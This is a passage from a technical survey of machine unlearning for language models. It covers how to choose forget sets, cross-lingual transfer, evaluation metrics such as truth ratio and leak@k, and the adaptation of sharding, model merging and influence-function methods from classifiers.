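Suppose there are 200 such replies, each with a probability of 0.004. The model then reveals the fact 80% of the time, even though no single reply is likely. If training eliminates ten of the replies and the other 190 don't change, the model still reveals the fact 76% of the time. The bound limits the probability of only one wording. Even if each of 115 wordings met the bound of 0.009 from the earlier example, their total probability could still be close to 1. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not control paraphrases, and they suggest that a bound that did so would have to define forgetting by meaning instead of wording.

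Nobody can list every member of $S_f$, so nobody can compute the sum or train on the whole set. For a classifier, the corresponding set contains one label. A classifier must still generalise from the pictures in the forget set to others of the same class. A language model must likewise generalise to other questions, but it must also generalise across answers.

### The order of earlier training

Whether suppressing one wording also suppresses another can depend on the model's training history. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, using 40 requests for help with something illegal. For each request, they wrote a refusal and two compliant replies that meant the same but used different words. They trained the model on the three kinds of reply in separate stages, trying all six orders, and then used gradient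 ascent to suppress one of the compliant wordings.

In the two orders where the model learned the targeted wording first, the other compliant wording also became unlikely, and both ended up less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became unlikely. Yu and colleagues call these outcomes deep and superficial forgetting. The data and the unlearning method were the same in all six orders, so the method alone didn't determine how deep the forgetting went. The experiment is small, with one model and prompts that follow one pattern, and it doesn't explain why learning the targeted wording first leads to deeper forgetting.

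In larger experiments, they trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, one of which taught refusals, and then made them unlearn the refusals. The models nearly always forgot refusals most slowly when they had learned them in the last stage. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals in the first stage, and by 2.9 if it had learned them in the last.

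Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about training order for a much simpler model, a linear regression with more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Training fits the model to dataset A and then to dataset B, or the reverse, with a penalty for moving far from the previous parameters. The data come from continuous distributions. Both versions then undergo gradient ascent on the squared error of the same $k$ forget examples, whose input vectors are linearly independent. If $X$ is the matrix of those inputs, $\eta$ the step size and $\Delta_t$ the difference between the two versions' parameters after $t$ steps, then

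$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right) \Delta_{t-1}.$$

The correct answers for the forget examples cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. The matrix stretches $\Delta$ in every direction that the forget inputs span, so the two versions move apart. The theorem concerns their predictions on at least $k$ test inputs, also from a continuous distribution. With probability one, there are positive constants $c$ and $g$ such that, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the predictions is at least

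$$c\,(1+g)^{2t}.$$

If $g$ is 0.05, this lower bound grows about 130-fold every 50 steps. Eventually the two versions are too far apart to both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error eventually runs off to infinity anyway, so the experiments with language models, which diverged within a few steps, are more relevant in practice. The theorem also assumes that both histories have the same retrained model as their target. If the order of training counts as part of the training procedure, each history has its own retrained model, and the theorem doesn't rule out matching each one. It doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, as many of those described above do.

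A linear regression predicts a single number, so the theorem's dependence on training order arises even without text generation, and a classifier trained in stages could have the same problem. Only the split between deep and superficial forgetting requires a model that can give the same answer in different words.

### From a request to a forget set

The experiments so far began with a forget set that had already been chosen. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song, but somebody then has to choose which texts to give the unlearning method. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for studying this step, called CleanSlate, which contains 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books. A passage counts as extractable if a model, given 100 characters of a work, assigns the next 100 characters a probability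 of at least 0.001.

Each request in the benchmark lists up to 50 works that the model can partly recite. Ideally, the model would stop reciting those works but still be able to recite others and answer questions about both groups. The benchmark has 12,088 of these questions, including one about where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

Finding every source of a song is difficult because its words appear in many documents. In one training corpus, at least 147 documents contain phrases of five or more words from "Never Gonna Give You Up", and together these phrases cover 94% of the song. Jha and colleagues found its lyrics in a file of Python code, a news report about a flash mob and a sandwich review. Some of a song's words may also be older than the song. About 20% of a song by The Weeknd was already in a corpus compiled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

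The researchers built forget sets with three kinds of text search and, for comparison, also used the text of the requested works directly. The table averages results over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first two result columns show how far the number of extractable passages fell, and the last two show changes in accuracy in percentage points. The UNDIAL method lowers the true token's logit by a fixed amount and trains the model towards the resulting distribution.

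| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | Questions about works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 7% to 11% | 19% to 21% | −1.5 to −2.3 | −0.2 to −0.6 |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 85% to 98% | 79% to 87% | −1.6 to −2.5 | −1.3 to −5.3 |
| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100% | 85% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100% | 84% | −2.6 | +0.1 |

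Whenever the model stopped reciting the requested works, it also stopped reciting most of the others. The same was true across all six models in the study, where SimNPO with the works' own text removed 99% of the requested passages and 86% of the rest. The models seem to have lost much of their general ability to recite, rather than forgetting fifty particular works. This may be partly because the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which gave other songs and books no direct protection. The forget sets made from the works themselves were also larger than those made from searches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of which texts the researchers chose.

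Knowledge of the works mostly survived. After SimNPO with the works' own text, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 could no longer recite any of the requested passages or 72% of the others, but its accuracy on the questions fell only from 27.3% to 26.3%. Qwen3-8B was an exception. It lost 21.9 of its 34.7 points with SimNPO, though only 5.2 with UNDIAL. The losses may be small partly because Jha and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two other models could answer without seeing the text, so many of the facts are probably also available in summaries and reviews.

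This is roughly what a copyright holder wants, apart from the damage to other works, but it would be a failure for someone who wants a model to forget a home address.

### Other languages and scripts

A translation states the same fact in almost entirely different tokens, so it is a demanding test of whether forgetting goes beyond the wording used in training. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B facts in ten languages about events after its release, such as Hurricane Helene. They then made it unlearn those facts in one language and tested it in all ten. The model was meant to keep similar facts about related topics, such as Hurricane Milton. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, averaged over the choice of language.

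| Model | Forgotten facts, same language | Forgotten facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, same language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Retrained | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Forgetting carried over to the other languages almost completely, but the protection of neighbouring facts did not, presumably because the retain set was only in the language of unlearning. There were also large differences between languages that are not visible in the averages. After gradient ascent with retain training in Bengali, the overlap between the model's English replies and the forgotten answers was still 0.519. When the unlearning was in English, the overlap in Bengali was 0.009.

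Shao and colleagues also asked each question in three wordings they had not used in unlearning. Scores on the forgotten facts were within −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points of those for the original wording, so the forgetting carried over to reworded questions. This is good evidence that a forget set doesn't need to include every way of asking a question. It is weaker evidence about whether the set needs to include every way of answering, because the expected answers were short and the scores measured how closely a reply matched their wording.

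Forgetting spread less when a model had learned the facts in only one language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about TOFU's fictional authors in English, then trained it to refuse some of the questions about them. The model scored 93 out of 100 on the English versions of those questions before unlearning. Refusal training in English lowered that score by 90 points, compared with 17 for training in German and 7 for training in Chinese. Unlearning tended to transfer better between languages that share a script or a family, and when it was done in a language common in the model's original training data. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44, even though it had scored only 11 on the English questions before unlearning.

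A model can score poorly in a language even when it has the knowledge being tested. The model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 when asked in German, but its score rose by 61 points when the researchers told it to reply in English. It had understood the German questions and could find the facts, but its main difficulty was stating them in German. This was before any unlearning, so a model can fail to express a fact it knows even when nobody has tried to suppress it.

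Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on the alphabet used to test it. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) removed from Llama 3 the part of its parameters associated with the forgotten TOFU authors. After unlearning in English, the model passed a statistical comparison with the retrained model in English, Spanish and Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi carried over inconsistently to the other languages.

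Failing this comparison doesn't prove that the model still knew the facts, because a model that is broken in some other way also fails it. In a more direct test of how the languages are connected, Lizzo and Heck found that the parameters associated with the facts overlapped considerably between languages. Removing the shared parameters caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing the parameters specific to one language mainly affected that language.

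## How can one tell whether a language model has forgotten?

Checking an image classifier takes one pass through the network per picture. That pass gives the probabilities of all $K$ labels, which are the classifier's entire output. One can then compute forget accuracy, the share of forget-set pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, by counting. The right value may be hard to decide, because a model retrained without fifty of the cat pictures would still recognise most of those fifty.

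A language model has too many possible replies to list. Their number quickly exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) note in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. Researchers can compute the probability of a particular text, but this covers only the texts they think to test. They can also let the model write replies and read them, though they will see only the ones that happen to come up.

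### A high loss on the forgotten text

Yao and colleagues found that the loss on the forget set, the simplest thing to measure, is a poor guide to whether a language model has forgotten. They used gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful samples had passed 60, yet the model still answered harmful prompts with insults. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it produced nothing but whitespace. Their evidence about the replies is a handful of printed examples, but the mismatch between the loss and the model's behavior is large. With classifiers, they write, the loss on forgotten examples is often a strong sign of how well unlearning has worked.

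If the loss of 60 is an average per token, as is usual, the typical token of the forgotten text had a probability of about $10^{-26}$. A model that chose evenly among 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12, so this model gave those texts a far lower probability than ignorance alone would explain.

If a ten-label classifier's loss on an example is above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, the old label has a probability below 1/10, so some other label must be more likely and the answer has changed. No loss on a single text, however high, proves the same about a language model, because making one reply practically impossible leaves almost all the probability for other replies, which may be just as harmful. The loss also depends on contexts that the model may never reach, since teacher forcing supplies the opening words of the reference text even when the model would no longer write them.

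### Scoring the wording

Maini and colleagues scored the answers in TOFU, their benchmark of invented authors, in three ways that most later work has copied. One is the probability of the reference answer $a$ to a question $q$, adjusted for its length $|a|$ in tokens:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the earlier answer "In Lima.", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it is 0.71. If "Lima" becomes a thousand times less likely, the score drops to 0.071. In an answer of 22 tokens, the same change to one token lowers the score by only 27%, because the mean also includes the other 21. The score can therefore stay fairly high after the model has lost the one word that matters. It can also fall while the model still expresses the fact in other words.

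ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the reply the model writes under greedy decoding. One reference answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A wrong reply that only replaces "Historical Fiction" with "fantasy" shares eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while the correct reply "She is a historical novelist" scores 0.1. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes both kinds of error on TOFU. ROUGE works better when the reference answer is only a keyword or two, but even then it misses equivalent answers in different words.

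Some researchers therefore ask another language model to judge an answer's meaning. The instructions in *Unlearning That Lasts* tell the judge to accept "Washington" but not "George" as the name of the first American president, and to accept "around 8 by 12 inches" for a sheet of paper that measures 8.27 by 11.69 inches. Grading free-text answers requires many small decisions like these, which checking a classifier's label does not.

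Maini and colleagues' third score, the truth ratio, asks whether the model still prefers the true answer to false ones:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer and the $\hat a_i$ are five false answers in a similar form, all written by GPT-4. For Montenegro, one false answer replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance". The score uses a paraphrase because training on the reference wording had inflated the probability of that particular wording. A ratio far below 1 means the model favours the truth. Some later papers invert the ratio, so that a lower value means more forgetting. The score tests only one paraphrase and five alternatives, and it doesn't show whether the model would write any of them.

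Even a model that never saw the answer may not have a truth ratio of exactly 1, since some true answers are easier to guess than the false ones. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. They compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, plot the cumulative distribution for each model, and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. TOFU calls the resulting p-value forget quality, and many of the results above rely on it.

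A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to detect with small forget sets. A gap of about 0.10 is enough for a p-value below 0.05 with the 400 questions about twenty authors, but the 40 questions about two authors require a gap of about 0.30. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the model still works. When Maini and colleagues removed larger groups of authors, the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

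Extraction strength measures how much of the start of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines it as $1 - k/T$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is the earliest position from which the model's continuation matches the reference to the end. If a model needs the first 19 tokens of a 22-token answer to produce the last three, and those three are a name that is the only secret in the answer, it scores 0.14. That is close to 0, the score for perfect forgetting, even though the model has revealed the secret.

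*OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested measures of forgetting on more than 450 models and found extraction strength the most reliable overall. The truth ratio was better at telling models with the knowledge from models without it, but was less reliable when the models were changed afterwards. Raw probabilities and ROUGE were middling on both counts.

For MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels, Lee and colleagues separate recitation from knowledge:

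$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{\le l}),\, x_{>l}\big), \qquad \text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a) \in Q} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big).$$

VerbMem gives the model the opening tokens of a passage it was meant to forget and compares its continuation with the real one. KnowMem compares the model's answers to questions about the passages with reference answers. The two measures can give opposite results, as in the previous section, where NPO nearly stopped the model from reciting the news articles but left much of its knowledge of them.

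Lee and colleagues' version of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, which mixes the predictions of two models and uses no dictionary of substitutes, also reduced recitation of the novels much more than knowledge of them. Recitation fell from 99.8 to 18.0, but knowledge fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. The retrained model scored 14.3 on recitation and 28.9 on knowledge, so Lee and colleagues' model would have passed, or nearly passed, a check limited to recitation.

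### Asking for the same fact in two ways

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach examined a related disagreement in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025). They trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as others, in varied wording. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions such as who employs a given person, without using the biographies in the unlearning.

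In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20%. But when the model was given a biography that stopped just before the employer's name, it often supplied the name. It did so about 20 percentage points more often for people whose biographies had appeared frequently in training. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly. The gap between the two tests was wider for larger models.

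Krishnan and colleagues summarise this as a growing disagreement between checks based on probability and checks based on generated text. The experiment with different model sizes supports a narrower claim. Both of its tests score generated text with ROUGE-L, so they differ in the task, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

Krishnan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a larger model whose training data are public, for facts such as capital cities in new wordings. Separately, they showed it a question with its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". For facts that were frequent in the training data, the model could stop giving the answer while its score on the true-or-false test stayed at 99% or more of the original. Rarer facts declined on both tests. This is good evidence that the two tests give different results, but it comes from only one size of model.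 It also shows that a large output space isn't the only thing that makes checking hard, because the form of the question had concealed knowledge that a test with just two possible answers uncovered.

### One reply or many

Most of these tests use greedy decoding, which gives the same reply every time, whereas chatbots usually sample. Suppose a model reveals a forgotten fact in 1% of its sampled replies to a question. Greedy decoding will probably never show it. Somebody who asks 128 times and gets independent replies will see the fact at least once with probability

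$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72.$$

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how much greedy decoding misses in models that had not undergone unlearning. They gave the models 50 tokens from a training text and computed the probability of the true continuation. All but one of the sampling schemes they tried recovered more texts than greedy decoding once allowed about 3 to 20 attempts per text.

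The probability of one exact continuation is easy to compute, because it is a product of token probabilities. Including near misses takes far more computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000, allowing two wrong tokens in a four-token name means adding up the probabilities of about six billion strings. Tiwari and Suh also found that, under one common sampling scheme, allowing one or two wrong tokens made extraction no more likely for 85% to 95% of names, since a wrong token usually leads the model away from the rest of the name. They suggest comparing meanings instead of tokens.

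Scholten and colleagues turned sampling into a test with a guarantee. They draw $n$ replies to a question, count the number $S$ that leak, and compute an upper limit on the true chance of a leak. The limit is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$, and it holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If no reply leaks, it simplifies to

$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

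If a model answers the same question 128 times without leaking the information it was meant to forget, a tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in any one reply is at most 2.3%. With 1,024 such replies, that limit falls to 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the model leaks in no more than one reply in a million, the tester would need about three million replies to that question, all without a leak.

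Scholten and colleagues applied this to the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge, but sampling produced correct answers again, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. This is less bad than it sounds, because the limit always lies above the observed rate. Even if none of 28 sampled replies leaked the answer, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 10%. Scholten and colleagues also counted any reply containing the right keyword as a leak, and they had no Llama 2 retrained without Harry Potter to measure how often a guess would contain it.

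Their remedy is to make the model's replies to forgotten questions less varied. An extra loss lowers the entropy of its predictions on those questions, which makes sampled replies more like the greedy one. Another loss pulls slightly the other way to preserve variety elsewhere. They also switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in a reply passes a threshold. These measures reduce the risk if the greedy reply is harmless, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone, and the switch doesn't protect against anyone who can run the model with other settings.

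### The worst of k replies

The average leak rate over sampled replies can hide large changes on individual questions, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) show in *Leak@k*. After unlearning with NPO on TOFU, 19% of the questions the model was meant to forget leaked under greedy decoding. With sampling, those questions leaked in only 62% of replies, but the questions that had looked safe leaked in 11%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the average was 20.5%, close to the greedy rate.

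They therefore score the worst reply. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores, between 0 and 1, of $k$ independent replies to a question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big].$$

When each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance of at least one leak in $k$ attempts. One could estimate it by drawing $k$ replies and taking the maximum, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, usually 200, count the $c$ replies that leak, and compute

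$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ replies picked at random from the $n$ include no leaks. With $n = 200$ and $k = 128$, one leaking reply gives an estimate of 0.64 and two give 0.87. The estimate is right on average but varies a lot for any single question. Averaging over TOFU's 400 forgotten questions reduces this variation, and in 25 repetitions of the whole test the standard deviation stayed below 0.01.

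For graded scores such as ROUGE, they sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, set $s_{(0)} = 0$, and use

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(s_{(j)} - s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1 - \binom{j-1}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right),$$

which applies the same counting argument at every possible threshold. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) has since adopted the measure, with 200 replies and $k = 64$.

The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained to forget 20 TOFU authors. A separate model checked whether each reply implied the reference answer. The last column is the average score for replies about authors the model should remember. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that ranks the forgetting and retaining objectives by priority instead of adding them together.

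| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies | 128 replies, compared with retrained | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 | +0.26 | 0.37 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.84 | +0.21 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.12 | 0.37 |
| NPO with low-entropy loss | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 | +0.14 | 0.38 |
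| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| RULE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.58 | 0.40 |

The low-entropy loss of Scholten and colleagues didn't help NPO here, though this test left out their switch to greedy decoding.

How much a model leaks also depends on how it samples. Many systems choose each token only from the most likely ones that together hold a share $p$ of the probability. With $p = 0.2$, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of replies, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities. The most likely token often holds more than 20% by itself, so it is the only one the model can choose. With $p = 1$, leakage rose steeply even at a low temperature. One question was about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930. At a low temperature, the worst of 128 replies after NPO gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan", with $p = 0.2$ and the right one, "Moshe Ben-David",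 with $p = 1$.

### Right answers from a model that never saw the data

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide only an illusion of forgetting, but the retrained model's results in the table weaken that conclusion. This model had never seen the forgotten authors, yet with 128 replies it correctly answered an average question with a probability of 0.62. Some answers are easy to guess. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that a retrained TOFU model correctly gives one author's gender and birthplace, and therefore illustrates forgetting with the occupations of the author's parents, which that model cannot supply.

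Taking the worst of many replies also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports a leak in one reply out of 200, it has a 47% chance of raising at least one false alarm across 128 replies.

The paper's opening example has the same problem. A news article in MUSE reports that a Polish bus route to Hel, number 666, will be renumbered 669. Models unlearned with three different methods gave irrelevant replies under greedy decoding, but all three gave 669 in the worst of 64 sampled replies. So did the retrained model. It could have guessed a number just above 666, or another article in the retain set may have mentioned the change. Either way, the example can't show that the unlearned models remembered the article.

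In two more of the paper's examples from MUSE, the retrained model also came up with the 11,000 job cuts at Vodafone and the 100 gigabytes of data that hackers stole from a Russian arms manufacturer. The Tel Aviv example is better evidence, because the retrained model's worst reply was still "Amos Golan".

Reisizadeh and colleagues also describe how a leak continues after its first token. Of 500 sampled replies to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, two contained the forgotten price, £45.50. The token "4" had a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, but the final "0" had a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5". They take this rise as a sign of remaining knowledge. Some of it probably is, but any model trained on a few prices would also give a zero there a high probability.

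A fair measure therefore compares the unlearned model's leak@k with the retrained model's, using the same questions, number of replies and sampling settings. At 128 replies, the original model's leak@k is 0.26 above the retrained model's and NPO's is 0.12 above it, so NPO removed about half of the excess. Gradient ascent with retain training removed about a fifth. The models should also be compared on each question, because an average can hide leaks. BLUR-NPO's average is lower than the retrained model's, but a model could reach such an average while still leaking names that nobody could guess, if it also avoided giving easily guessed genres.

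### Training on the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, uses the test as part of the training. After ordinary unlearning, it samples many replies to each forgotten question, adds those that a scoring rule identifies as leaks to the forget set, and trains again, repeating the cycle several times. It similarly adds good replies to the other questions to the retain set. Li and colleagues' bootstrapping, described earlier, also adds the model's own replies to the forget set, but it picks confident replies without checking whether they leak.

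On TOFU, RULE nearly eliminated leaks and slightly improved the answers about retained authors. Its score of 0.04 is far below the retrained model's 0.62, so RULE has trained the model to avoid even lucky guesses. This is useful for blocking dangerous information, but it goes too far if the aim is to resemble a model that never saw the data. A persistent observer might notice that the model never guesses right about certain authors. The result may also overstate how well RULE works if the same scoring rule is used both to pick the replies to suppress and to grade the outcome on the same questions.

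RULE was much less effective on the MUSE news articles. Leakage, measured by ROUGE recall, was 0.15 with one reply and 0.68 with 128, compared with 0.23 and 0.94 for NPO and 0.12 and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. The score on retained articles fell from 0.32 to 0.20. The results table has no row for the retrained model. This matters even more here than on TOFU because recall gives credit for each matching word, so the best of 128 replies will match some words of a short answer by chance.

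All these tests keep the questions fixed, a limitation that Scholten and colleagues acknowledge for their own guarantee. Lizzo and Heck warn more generally that passing a benchmark's test is weak evidence about what a model would reveal in other languages or under deliberate attack. Another test is to train the model a little more and see what returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* with Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%.

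Training on the forget set also teaches its content to a model that had not learned it before, so this test too needs the retrained model for comparison, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment on TOFU.

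## Which forgetting methods built for classifiers work on language models?

Gradient ascent and random relabeling, two simple methods for classifiers, need changes before they are useful on text. Researchers have also tried more complex classifier methods on language models. Some have trouble because a language model generates sequences instead of choosing labels, and others because the model is so large. One worked on a small text generator with almost no changes.

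### A vote among text generators

SISA, the sharding method described at the start, deletes an example by retraining only one of its separate models. Bourtoule and colleagues also divide each shard into slices and save the model after each slice, so retraining can resume from the last state saved before training reached the example. The deletion is exact because the models exchange no information during training and are combined only by a vote on each prediction.

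Voting works well when models choose from a short list of labels. With twenty models and ten labels, at least two models must agree, and usually most of them do. Suppose instead that we ask three language models where a novelist was born. One writes "She was born in Lima", another "The novelist comes from Lima" and the third "Lima is her birthplace". They agree on the fact, but each reply gets one vote. Voting word by word doesn't help either, because the first words differ too.

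Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues ran into this problem with a small text generator in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021). Each of the separate models produced its own sequence, the vote gave inaccurate predictions, and they judged SISA unsuitable for the task. The same problem arises outside text. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that estimate sums and counts or generate artificial data. A majority vote made no sense for these outputs, so the researchers added up the estimates and pooled the generated samples instead.

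Text generators have a fairly simple remedy too. The system can average the models' probabilities for the next token, pick one token, and append it to the text that all the models receive, so they always continue the same text. Deletion stays exact because the average depends on the training data only through the models. But every model has to run for every token. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) puts the computation for $n$ models at $n$ times that for one. A 500-token reply from twenty models therefore takes 10,000 passes instead of 500, while twenty classifiers need only twenty passes per picture.

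Sharding has other weaknesses that have little to do with outputs. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) argues that isolated models miss information spread across shards, and that this hurts language models especially because tokens depend on each other in complex ways. The first point is sound, but it applies to images as well, as SISA's large loss of accuracy on ImageNet showed. The point about tokens is weak if each shard consists of whole documents, since the dependencies within a document then stay intact.

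SISA also saves no time if every shard contains examples to forget. If 150 such examples fall at random into 20 shards, the average number of shards with none is $20 \times 0.95^{150} \approx 0.009$, so the system almost certainly has to retrain them all. Warnecke and colleagues had to retrain every shard in their experiment with text, and again when they used SISA to correct thousands of wrong labels in an image dataset. The problem is more likely with text, though, because one fact can appear in many documents.

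### Merging the models themselves

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, combine the models' parameters instead of their outputs. They divide the data into tasks, such as the posts of one user or the facts about one author. Starting from a pretrained model with parameters $\theta_0$, they train a separate copy on each task $c$ and record how far its parameters moved, $\tau_c = \theta_c - \theta_0$. The merged model is

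$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{c} \tau_c.$$

To forget task $u$, the method repeats the training on that task to recover $\tau_u$, then subtracts it. This leaves exactly the model that training without the task would have produced, provided that the repeated training gives the same numbers, which requires fixed random seeds and identical software and hardware. A single model generates the text, so there are no outputs from separate models to combine by voting.

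Simple merging can work badly when there are many tasks. After Kuo and colleagues merged models for all 200 TOFU authors, the average probability of the correct answers was only 0.09, about the same as before any training on TOFU. Accuracy held up reasonably well when they merged models for 500 Twitter users, whose posts the model had to label as positive or negative. Facts about one invented author don't help a model answer questions about another, whereas users express feelings in similar ways, and the pretrained model could already recognise sentiment. The difference in results may therefore not be due to one task requiring labels and the other requiring text.

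Their improved method, SIFT-Masks, randomly assigns each parameter a direction, up or down, before any training. Training on a task can then move a parameter only in that direction or leave it unchanged. For each task, the system stores a mask, with one bit per parameter, that records which parameters moved. To answer a question about a task, it applies only the merged changes that the task's mask selects. No mask depends on another task's data, so deleting one task leaves the other masks valid. The probability of correct TOFU answers rose to 0.94. Deleting 500 tasks one after another took about 250 times less computation than retraining after each deletion.

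Exact unlearning is therefore possible for a model that writes text, within limits. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the masks for 500 tasks take up about as much storage as 16 models, and choosing a mask requires knowing which author a question is about. More importantly, the method can delete only data added in this way after pretraining, not anything already in the original model.

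### Calculating how the parameters would have changed

Another family of methods estimates what retraining would have done to the parameters. It builds on influence functions, which statisticians use to measure how much a fitted model depends on a data point. Let $Z$ be the affected training examples, $\tilde Z$ their corrected versions and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. Warnecke and colleagues' second-order update is

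$$\Delta = -H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Replacing $Z$ with $\tilde Z$ changes the gradient to the expression in brackets, and the update moves the parameters to where the gradient should be zero again. Leaving $\tilde Z$ empty deletes the examples. A first-order update needs less computation because it replaces $H^{-1}$ with a small constant. This is equivalent to taking one step of gradient ascent on the old examples and gradient descent on the new ones.

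For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would fill about 44 terabytes for a model with 3.3 million parameters and about 200 exabytes for one with 7 billion. An image classifier with the same number of parameters would have an equally large Hessian. Warnecke and colleagues avoided storing the matrix by approximating its effect on the gradient in many small steps, using only lists of $p$ numbers.

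They tested both updates on a network with 3.3 million parameters that wrote text one character at a time. They trained it on *Alice in Wonderland* with an added sentence, repeated many times, in which Alice gives a telephone number of 5 to 20 digits. The trained model completed the sentence with that number. To remove the number, they replaced its digits with a phrase of the same length from the novel, such as "under the mouse", and applied one update.

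They measured success by exposure:

$$\log_2 |Q| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s),$$

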